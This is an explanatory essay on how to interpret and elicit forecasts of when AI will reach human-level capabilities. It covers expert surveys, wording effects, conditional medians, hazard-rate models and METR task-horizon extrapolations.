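The AI Impacts surveys show that answers can change a lot when the target hardly changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. It compares the results with those of a 2022 survey of 738 researchers and the original 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents and was reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

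Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which companies could build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

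Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$'s curve gives to arrival by year $t$, the combined forecast is the average over all $N$ respondents:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

The 50% date is the year in which the combined forecast $\bar F$ reaches one half, not the opinion of a typical respondent. If half the group were sure of arrival by 2030 and the other half were sure it would take more than a century, $\bar F$ would reach 50% in 2030, even though no respondent thought arrival by then was 50% likely.

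| Survey round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

One could therefore cite the same 2023 survey to report that AI researchers gave an even chance of machines outdoing people at everything by 2047, or that they didn't expect it until the next century. The first date is for every task and the second is for every occupation. The researchers gave a 10% chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2027 and in every occupation by 2037.

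The gap is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to automate. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who forecast full automation had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general, though the survey can't show that this happened.

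Researchers don't seem to have had a settled opinion about the distant future before they were asked, so neither the 2047 nor the 2116 figure should be taken as what they "really" think. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such effects of wording among the main limitations of expert surveys, along with the chance that respondents are unusually optimistic about AI.

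AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier forecast, for tasks, has been reported far more widely than the later one, for occupations, although the survey papers gave them equal prominence. It pools the 2023 answers to both questions, fits more flexible curves and takes the median forecast instead of the average. This gives a 20% date of 2048, a 50% date of 2073 and an 80% date of 2103. The older method, applied to occupations alone, gives an 80% date of 2843, which presumably reflects the tail of a fitted curve more than anyone's opinion. The pooled 50% date is a reasonable compromise if both questions describe the same event, but if respondents thought of them as different events, it doesn't estimate the date of either.

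The 2024 figures come from the latest round of the survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the researchers invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies (a response rate of about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey drew names from. The answers date from December 2024, more than 18 months before publication and before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 appeared, so it would be wrong to quote 2042 as the respondents' view today.

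The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations has narrowed to 56 years, but it is still longer than most careers. So when a speaker says that machines are nowhere close to doing "everything humans do", it is worth asking about a few specific tasks and jobs. If the answers are inconsistent, the speaker can decide which to change.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The same surveys found a second effect of wording, unrelated to the target. Grace and colleagues randomly divided respondents between two versions of every question about timing. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, people named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. In the "fixed-years" version, they gave the probability of reaching it within, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years.

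Both versions concern the same distribution of arrival dates, so the answers should agree. In 2023 the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away (about 2057) in the fixed-years group. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Respondents were assigned to a version at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a pattern that appeared in all three years.

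Two explanations are plausible, though the comparison doesn't test them. Asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it will, which may sway people who would otherwise have allowed for "never". Mentioning 50 years may make that seem a normal length of time to consider, much as the ranges in the surveys of "recently" may have influenced what people counted as long ago.

For someone interviewing a single sceptic, the remedy is to ask both for the chance of AGI by a given year and for the year by which she thinks AGI has a given chance of arriving. She might say that there is only a 10% chance by 2036 and, a few minutes later, give it an even chance by 2038. Her answers would put 40 percentage points of probability into two years. She may have a reason, such as a huge data centre due to open in 2037, but more likely she has never compared the two answers. Asking only one of the questions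 would not reveal this.

In 2023 both groups gave forecasts shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so expectations had shifted by more than this effect could hide. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when anything will happen, at least as long as the wording stays the same between rounds.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date without asking for one. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. This lends some support to the earlier date, but each respondent judged only one area of AI, and machines could not do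 everything until the last area reached human level.

### Three ways to replace programmers

Even if a speaker confirms that "AI is nowhere close to replacing programmers" is a claim about dates, "replacing programmers" could still mean at least three things.

| | Finishing set projects | Doing the whole job | Taking the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | A system completes projects that take a professional about a week, from a written brief and without help | Unaided machines can do everything programmers do, including working out what the client wants and repairing old systems | The number of people employed as programmers in the United States falls to half its 2025 level |
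| Compared with | The median professional programmer | Experienced programmers in the same firm | Employment in 2025 |
| Reliability | At least 90% of projects pass the client's own tests | No more serious faults than the human team over a year | Whatever employers will accept |
| Cost | Less than the programmer's pay | Less than the whole team, including the cost of mistakes | Whatever employers will pay |
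| Demonstration or wide use | One public demonstration | Trials in several firms | Wide use |
| Physical work | None | None, so a person may still replace a broken server | None |

The thresholds of 90% and one half are arbitrary, and the speaker should be free to change them before she gives a date. Picking some figure matters more than picking the ideal one.

The same person can give very different dates for different milestones. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment processing site by 2028, but they didn't put the chance of automating every occupation at 50% until the next century. Many of them could have said in good faith that AI was close to doing a programmer's projects but nowhere close to doing the whole job.

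The targets don't have to be met in order from left to right, either. If AI tools let one programmer do the work of two, and companies want no more software than before, employment could halve even though machines still couldn't do the whole job. Or machines might become able to do the whole job without employment falling much, because clients want a person to hold responsible or because cheaper software leads companies to order far more of it. Someone choosing a degree should ask about employment, while a company deciding whether to build its own payment site only needs to know about set projects.

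The same questions apply to optimistic forecasts. According to Kahn, Amodei said in January 2026 that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. Since he gave different dates for the work and the jobs, the one-year forecast seems to be about whether AI can do all of a developer's work, while the five-year forecast is about employment, though in all white-collar work and not just programming. If a union official replied that AI is nowhere close to replacing programmers, she might mean that most of her members will still have their jobs in 2028, which is compatible with both forecasts.

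## Turning the claim into dates and probabilities

Once a speaker has chosen a target capability, a listener can turn "nowhere close" into a rough probability distribution over arrival dates. The listener can ask for the chance that the capability arrives by some near date, the median arrival date, a late date by which the speaker is fairly sure it will have arrived, and the chance that it never arrives.

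### Four questions, in order

An economist might say that AI is nowhere close to doing office work. When pressed, she might define the target as AI that can do every desk job as well as a good professional, at a similar cost.

The near date comes first because the speaker has already thought about it. Anyone who calls something "nowhere close" must doubt that it will come in the next few years, so to answer "What chance by the end of 2030?" she only has to say how strongly she doubts it. She gives an upper bound of 3%.

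Some people say there is no chance that the AI will arrive by the end of 2030. It can help to ask whether they would rather win a prize if it does arrive by then or if they draw the one red ball from a bag of a hundred. Someone who prefers the bag thinks the chance is below 1%. The listener can then add white balls until the choice becomes difficult. The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses bounds of the form "no earlier than 2035" in his predictions. Such a bound needs a similar follow-up, because the speaker might give an earlier arrival a 1% or a 10% chance.

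The next step is to ask for the median date, meaning the year by which the AI is as likely to have arrived as not, and to point out that "never" counts as not having arrived. She says 2055. "When do you expect it?" is a poor way to ask, because some people will name the most likely single year and others a year by which they are fairly sure it will have arrived.

She gives 2100 as the date by which she is 90% sure it will have arrived. She also gives a 15% chance that it never arrives, because a catastrophe or a permanent ban might stop the research. These probabilities add up to 105%, so one of them has to change. She lowers the chance of arrival by 2100 to 80%, which leaves 5% for arrival after that.

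Her answers also imply a hazard rate, the chance of arrival per year given that the capability has not yet arrived. It averages about 0.7% a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030, and about 2.6% a year from then until 2055. She should be able to say why the yearly chance more than triples after 2030. Perhaps she expects offices to have reorganised their records by then so that machines can use them. If she has no reason, she may want to raise the 3% or choose a date later than 2055.

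Some of the questions ask for a probability and others ask for a year, which helps reveal the wording effects that surveys have found. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that the forecasting literature doesn't clearly show which way of asking produces more accurate predictions.

It's easy to overlook the possibility that the AI in question will never be built. The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to their respondents' answers always rise to 100% eventually, so they can't represent the view of a respondent who allows for that possibility.

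A speaker can give most of a probability distribution in one sentence. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts the gap between AI able to handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI clearly beyond the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than a year, a 50% chance of less than four years, and a 75% chance of less than ten. A reader can see both the median forecast and how much longer the wait might be.

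### Why one year isn't enough

People who give a number usually give only one, as in "I have five-year timelines". That number could be the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely year) of their distribution, and they may not have decided which.

The average wait is useless if "never" has any probability. If someone is 95% sure that AGI will arrive within ten years and gives the other 5% to "never", their average wait is infinite or undefined, depending on how "never" is treated. Averaging only over the cases in which AGI arrives avoids this, but a small chance of a very long wait can still account for most of the average. With a 90% chance of a five-year wait and a 10% chance of a 200-year wait, the average is 24.5 years, although AGI doesn't arrive then in either case.

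The mode, or single most likely year, can also mislead. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought examines Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of his distribution, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

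Ord also divides this forecast by US presidential term:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet he could truthfully say that such AI probably won't arrive before 2029. Readers who saw that remark next to a sceptic's "nowhere close" could think the two agree. But he also gives better than even odds that it will arrive by January 2033, which many sceptics would reject.

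The same year can also mean different things in Kokotajlo's forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. So 2028 is both his median year for automating coding at an AI company and his most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly everything.

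Ord thinks policymakers would misunderstand even the median. If they heard "four years", nearly all of them would take it to mean three to five, although Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years. Ord would rather they concluded that nobody knows, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one in five chance it will fall outside even that range. He adds that most people treat a named year as the point at which they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects such complaints in 2027 because of the scenario's title, although the scenario was meant as an illustration.

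Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reported in August 2026 that Ord still had the same median but couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

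Two people can seem to disagree when one warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and the other says it will more likely take 10 or 20. Ord says that both statements are true on his own broad distribution. The first person is pointing to an outcome that would matter greatly even if it is unlikely, and the second to the outcome he thinks more likely. Many arguments about whether AGI is close could be like this, and asking both people for the probability of AGI by 2030 would show whether they actually disagree.

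He also argues that everyone's distribution should be broad, because well-informed people disagree so much. A narrow forecast implies that many of them have almost no chance of being right. This argument is persuasive for someone who can't tell which experts know more, but weaker for someone who has found a specific mistake in one side's reasoning. Some of the disagreement also comes from people forecasting different capabilities, which is no reason to be less certain about any one capability.

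The width of a distribution can change a decision even if its median doesn't. Ord used to think there wasn't time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have a real effect. But he gives only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. If the book would be worthless in that case and unaffected otherwise, it keeps 80% of its expected value. Someone who thought only in terms of "short timelines" might have decided not to write it.

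### What a bound leaves open

It is easier to get a bound from a sceptic than to get a median. Listeners who try to work out the median from the bound have to assume how the chance of arrival changes over time. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, their median, if there is one, is more than ten years away, but it could be any date after that.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate: if AGI hasn't arrived yet, it has the same chance of arriving next year as in any other year. Let $T$ be the number of years until arrival and $\lambda$ the hazard rate. The chance of arrival within $t$ years is then

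$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Setting this to 0.10 at $t = 10$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.9}{10} \approx 0.0105$$

or slightly over 1% a year. The median is the time at which the formula reaches one half, which is $\ln 2/\lambda$, or about 66 years. The chance within five years is about 5%.

This model suits a breakthrough that could come at any time without warning. It also assumes that progress doesn't build up, so after ten years of research without AGI, someone who believes in a constant hazard rate will again give a 10% chance for the next ten years.

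A lognormal distribution assumes something different. It is a bell curve for the logarithm of the wait, and it makes sense if the wait depends on several factors that multiply together, such as the size of the technical gap and the speed at which computing power grows. A wait of half the median or less is then as likely as a wait of twice the median or more. With a median of $m$ years and a spread of $\sigma$,

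$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the speaker's median is 25 years. The bell curve has 10% of its area below −1.28, so $\sigma = \ln(25/10)/1.28 \approx 0.715$. That gives about a 1% chance of AGI within five years.

| Years from now | Constant hazard rate | Lognormal, median 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1% |
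| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 19% | 38% |
| 25 | 23% | 50% |
| 50 | 41% | 83% |
| 100 | 65% | 97% |

Two people could therefore give the same answer about the next ten years and have medians 41 years apart. The person with the later median also thinks AGI is about four times as likely to arrive within five years as the other person does. A government worried about the next parliament would find her forecast less reassuring than the other person's, while one planning pensions for the 2060s would find it much more sceptical.

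In the lognormal example, the hazard rate is almost zero in the first year and rises to about 2.7% a year by year ten. It peaks at about 4.5% a year around year 30 and then slowly declines. The early rise fits the view that today's research is bringing AGI nearer. There is also a case for the later decline. A reply in a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly further into the future. If fast growth in both hasn't produced AGI by 2050, the chance of AGI each year may fall as growth slows.

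Asking "If ten years pass and it still hasn't arrived, what chance would you give the ten years after that?" also helps to tell these views apart. The person with the constant hazard rate would say 10%, while the person with the lognormal distribution would say about 31%. Real people won't follow either curve exactly, but a speaker who says "about the same as now" has a much later median than one who says "a lot higher by then".

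Both curves eventually reach 100%, so a listener has to account for "never" separately. If the speaker with the constant hazard rate still gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, but also a 20% chance of never arriving, her median moves from about 66 years to about 73. If she thinks "never" is more likely than not, she has no median date.

### "2050, if it comes at all"

Many published dates are conditional medians, which assume that the capability will arrive eventually or before some cutoff. People who quote them often leave out this condition.

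The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's expert panel in April and May 2026. The forecasts concerned a commercially available AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

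Panelists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. They then gave a year on the assumption that this would happen. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% removes the assumption:

$$P(\text{by 2050}) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by 2050} \mid \text{before 2100}) \approx 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

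| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's overall median is therefore later than 2050. It is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures reaches that level in about 2057, so reporting that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050 would put the median about seven years too early. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

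These overall figures are approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate lists of answers, and the same person may not be in the middle of both. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Chloe | 30% | 60% | 18% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the last column is 19%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact median if the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle of both lists. That pattern seems more natural than the one in the invented panel, so 40% is probably not far off, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

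The remaining 20% includes "never", arrival after 2100, and a world in which the system exists but most of the panel won't call it AGI. The panel could also take a few years to agree after the system appears, so some panelists may expect the technology earlier than the dates they gave.

The same hidden condition could affect the economist's median of 2055. If she was picturing only futures in which the AI arrives, her overall chance by 2055 would be half of 85%, or 42.5%. A straight line from there to her 80% by 2100 would put her median at about 2064, so a listener should return to the median after asking about "never".

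### Do Hassabis's two answers agree?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. That seems at odds with his "five to ten years", but he gave no probability for the range, so whether the two answers agree depends on what he meant by it.

| What "five to ten years" might mean | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2035 |
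|---|---|---|
| The middle 80% of his distribution | 10% | 90% |
| The middle half of his distribution | 25% | 75% |
| The earliest possible dates | almost none | not stated |
| From an even chance to near certainty | 50% | perhaps 90% |

Only the last of these matches the even chance he had just endorsed, and it is an unusual way to use a range. Someone who says a builder will finish in five to ten weeks doesn't normally mean the builder has an even chance of finishing before week five.

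Kahn's "within the decade" can't mean within ten years, because in the panel transcript the moderator said "by the end of the decade". If it did, Hassabis's median would be at the far end of his range.

heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* took the range to mean the earliest possible dates. The German news site's account of the podcast interview says that Hassabis expects AGI in five to ten years "at the earliest", though he had put no such limit on it. Readers of that account would take him to rule out AGI before 2031, while anyone who had heard the panel would put the chance at one half.

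At Stanford in May he answered "maybe" 2030, plus or minus a year, as McDowell transcribed it. If "plus or minus a year" is an 80% interval from the start of 2029 to the end of 2031, a bell curve over those years gives about a two in three chance by the end of 2030, somewhat higher than the even chance he gave in January. That reading would also make him far more certain than Kokotajlo, whose 80% interval is more than 20 years wide. This is hard to believe of someone who complained in the same talk about peers who are far too certain. He was more likely naming the centre of his forecast and a few years around it. An interviewer could have checked by asking what chance he gave to AGI arriving after 2035.

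### When the numbers seem too exact

A sceptic can be just as explicit, for example by putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%. That is a far stronger claim than people usually mean by "nowhere close", and listeners can see how strong it is. If she and Kokotajlo had the same system in mind, his estimate of 63% by about that date would be more than 600 times hers.

Her number also shows why listeners shouldn't assume a constant hazard rate by default. If a 0.1% chance over a little more than six years continued at the same rate, the median arrival date for AGI would be more than 4,000 years away. Hardly anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive in the 2030s thinks it is that far off. She presumably thinks that scientists still lack some basic idea, that finding it and then building a working system will take longer than six years, and that the chance will rise sharply once somebody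 finds it. If so, her underlying disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether that idea is missing, and a listener would learn more by asking about that than by arguing over whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.2%.

Many people would object to such numbers altogether, because a figure such as 3% may look like a measurement when it is only a feeling. Kent's colleagues thought that odds gave a false air of precision to judgments about Yugoslavia, and AGI is a harder subject. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" hundreds of times can find out whether it rains on about 30% of those days. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI's first arrival that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the most important limitation of expert surveys is that experts, however much they know about AI, have no track record of predicting AGI.

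A speaker can avoid most of the false precision by giving a bound or a range. If she says "less than 5% by the end of 2030", she doesn't claim to be able to tell 2% from 3%, but she still disagrees with anyone who says 20%. "Between 5% and 40% by 2040" is looser, but it rules out both near certainty and no chance. If she uses only vague words, each listener has to choose a number, and it may be one she would reject.

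Forecasters who give numbers, rather than saying only "longer than now", can also build up a record on nearer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest task horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a task horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the experts had expected by the end of the year had already happened. One result on one measure of software tasks can't show that 2050 is too late for AGI, but it is a reason to suspect that these experts underestimate the pace of progress.

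Some people can give a bound but sincerely have no median. They might be confident that nobody will build AGI by 2035, because too many discoveries would have to come first, yet have no idea whether those discoveries will take 30 years or 130. If pressed for a median year, they would probably make one up, so it is better to record the bound and leave the median blank.

Such an answer still commits the speaker to something, but sometimes to very little. Kokotajlo would agree with "less than 50% by the end of 2027", even though it sounds sceptical. A cautious speaker can always choose a bound so loose that almost nobody disputes it. A single outcome also can't prove a bound wrong unless the bound is extreme. If AGI arrives in 2030, someone who gave that less than a 10% chance can say that unlikely things happen, and she may be right. We would need many of her forecasts to see whether things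 she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

A speaker who gives a range of probabilities also leaves the decision-maker to choose which part of it to act on. If the chance of AGI by 2040 is 5%, a university might reasonably ignore AGI when it designs a new law degree, while at 40% it would want to teach the subject differently. An adviser who says "between 5% and 40%" may be describing her uncertainty honestly, but the university still has to decide how to design the degree. Ord compares officials who choose whichever timeline suits them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts agree that it might not.

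A speaker who thinks AGI is unlikely before 2035, but has no idea when it will come after that, can't also assure people that it is at least 50 years away. Her forecast is enough for a company choosing accounting software that it will replace in 2032, but it is much less help to a trainee accountant who expects to work until 2070.

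## Getting from a capability gap to a date

A sceptic who expects AGI in the 2050s will usually explain the date by listing what AI still can't do. That list implies a date only if the sceptic also assumes a rate of progress, just as a 100-mile journey takes a week on foot but two hours by car. A listener can ask what rate the sceptic is assuming.

The size of the gap also depends on how people measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, where each degree means the same amount of extra heat. A model could score 90% on an accountancy exam yet finish only a hundredth of the longest project an accountant takes on. One person could call that gap small and another could call it enormous, so they need to agree on a unit before they discuss the speed of progress.

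### Counting doublings

METR measures an AI model's task horizon in hours of skilled human work. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% task horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

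The hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks near its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

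*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the task horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) got 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. If growth continues at a steady rate, then

$$\text{time needed} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target length}}{\text{current length}}\right) \times \text{doubling time}$$

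The logarithm counts how many doublings lie between the current length and the target.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its task-horizon measurements. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that the model had completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. If the target is a working month of 167 hours, that is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings away. At an 80% success rate, the model's task horizon was about 3.1 hours, which leaves about 5.8 doublings.

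| Starting point, May 2026 | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 5.8 | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |

The earliest of these dates is March 2027 and the latest is September 2029. All of them use the same model and target length, so they differ only because of the assumed doubling rate and the required success rate. Extending the target to a working year would add 3.6 doublings, or 14 months at the four-month rate.

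These months run from May 2026, so a later calculation needs to update the starting point or subtract the time that has passed. In the November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, inferred it from Anthropic's own index of model capability, so it is not a METR measurement. From 35 hours in November, a month-long task is 2.3 doublings away, which gives August 2027 with a four-month doubling time and March 2028 with a seven-month one. Both dates are within about two months of those calculated from May.

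The formula can also be used in reverse, which is more useful with a sceptic. Suppose she says that no model will have a 50% task horizon of a working month before the end of 2040. That leaves 175 months from May 2026 for 3.4 doublings, so each would have to take more than four years, compared with three to seven months in METR's data. She may have a reason to expect such a slowdown, or she may think the 16-hour figure is wrong. She might also accept an early date for month-long software tasks because she thinks they have little to do with the AI she has in mind.

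### How far the numbers can be trusted

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind this figure. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few of the tasks. The long tasks are also the least well measured, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 it thought would take eight hours or more.

Uncertainty about a model's current time horizon can shift the projected date by more than a year. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Reaching a working month would take about five doublings from 5 hours but only 1.3 from 66, so at four months per doubling, the wait is either about 20 months or just over five. Lee concludes that nobody could tell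 whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Choosing a speed of progress is just as difficult. In January 2026, when the longest measured task horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted where it would be by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 appeared weeks later, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but her experience shows how quickly a sensible choice of speed can look out of date.

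Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's task horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time calculated partly from that easier range could underestimate how long later doublings will take. However, the easier range doesn't explain the most recent growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a task horizon of an hour, and the four doublings from there to 16 hours took about 15 months.

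Progress could slow down or speed up. METR has tried fitting an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, and rejects it because the data show no slowdown. But such a curve looks exponential early on, so the lack of a slowdown so far can't rule one out. Progress might also speed up if AI helps to build better AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If AI is the cause, the doubling time may keep shrinking, but growth that depends on spending will slow when the money runs short.

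Finally, METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, because they come with complete instructions and a computer can mark the results. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about a project's history and so take longer than an experienced employee would. It also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR expects task horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers, because its tasks are contrived and its sample of people is small and biased. That seems too strong, since a model that can do a day's programming without help is closer to doing a programmer's job than one that can manage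 ten minutes. But the calculation only gives a date for month-long tasks like METR's, and a listener needs a further argument to get a date for anything else.

### The same models on real work

In September 2026, OpenAI published its first figures, for January to July, on how often AI agents complete tasks that its own researchers give them. In an essay that month, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam read the results as flat. METR's measure had been climbing steeply over the previous year, so his reading suggested that gains on test tasks weren't carrying over to improving AI itself, the work that matters most to forecasts of rapid progress.

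The next set of figures, unlike the earlier ones, showed a rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November with a revised method, estimated that agents' success rate on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

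Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in the success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers have learned what agents are good at, the rate would go up even with no improvement in the models. The rise would understate the improvement if they have started delegating harder tasks. Success also varies by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

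Naam's November essay makes a narrower claim than "flat" progress. He estimates that agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is compatible with the large gains on longer tasks, because agents may be getting better at long tasks they used to fail while still failing one short task in five.

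Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. That would happen by late 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or by early 2032 if each takes seven. Naam would presumably choose a slower rate and get a later date.

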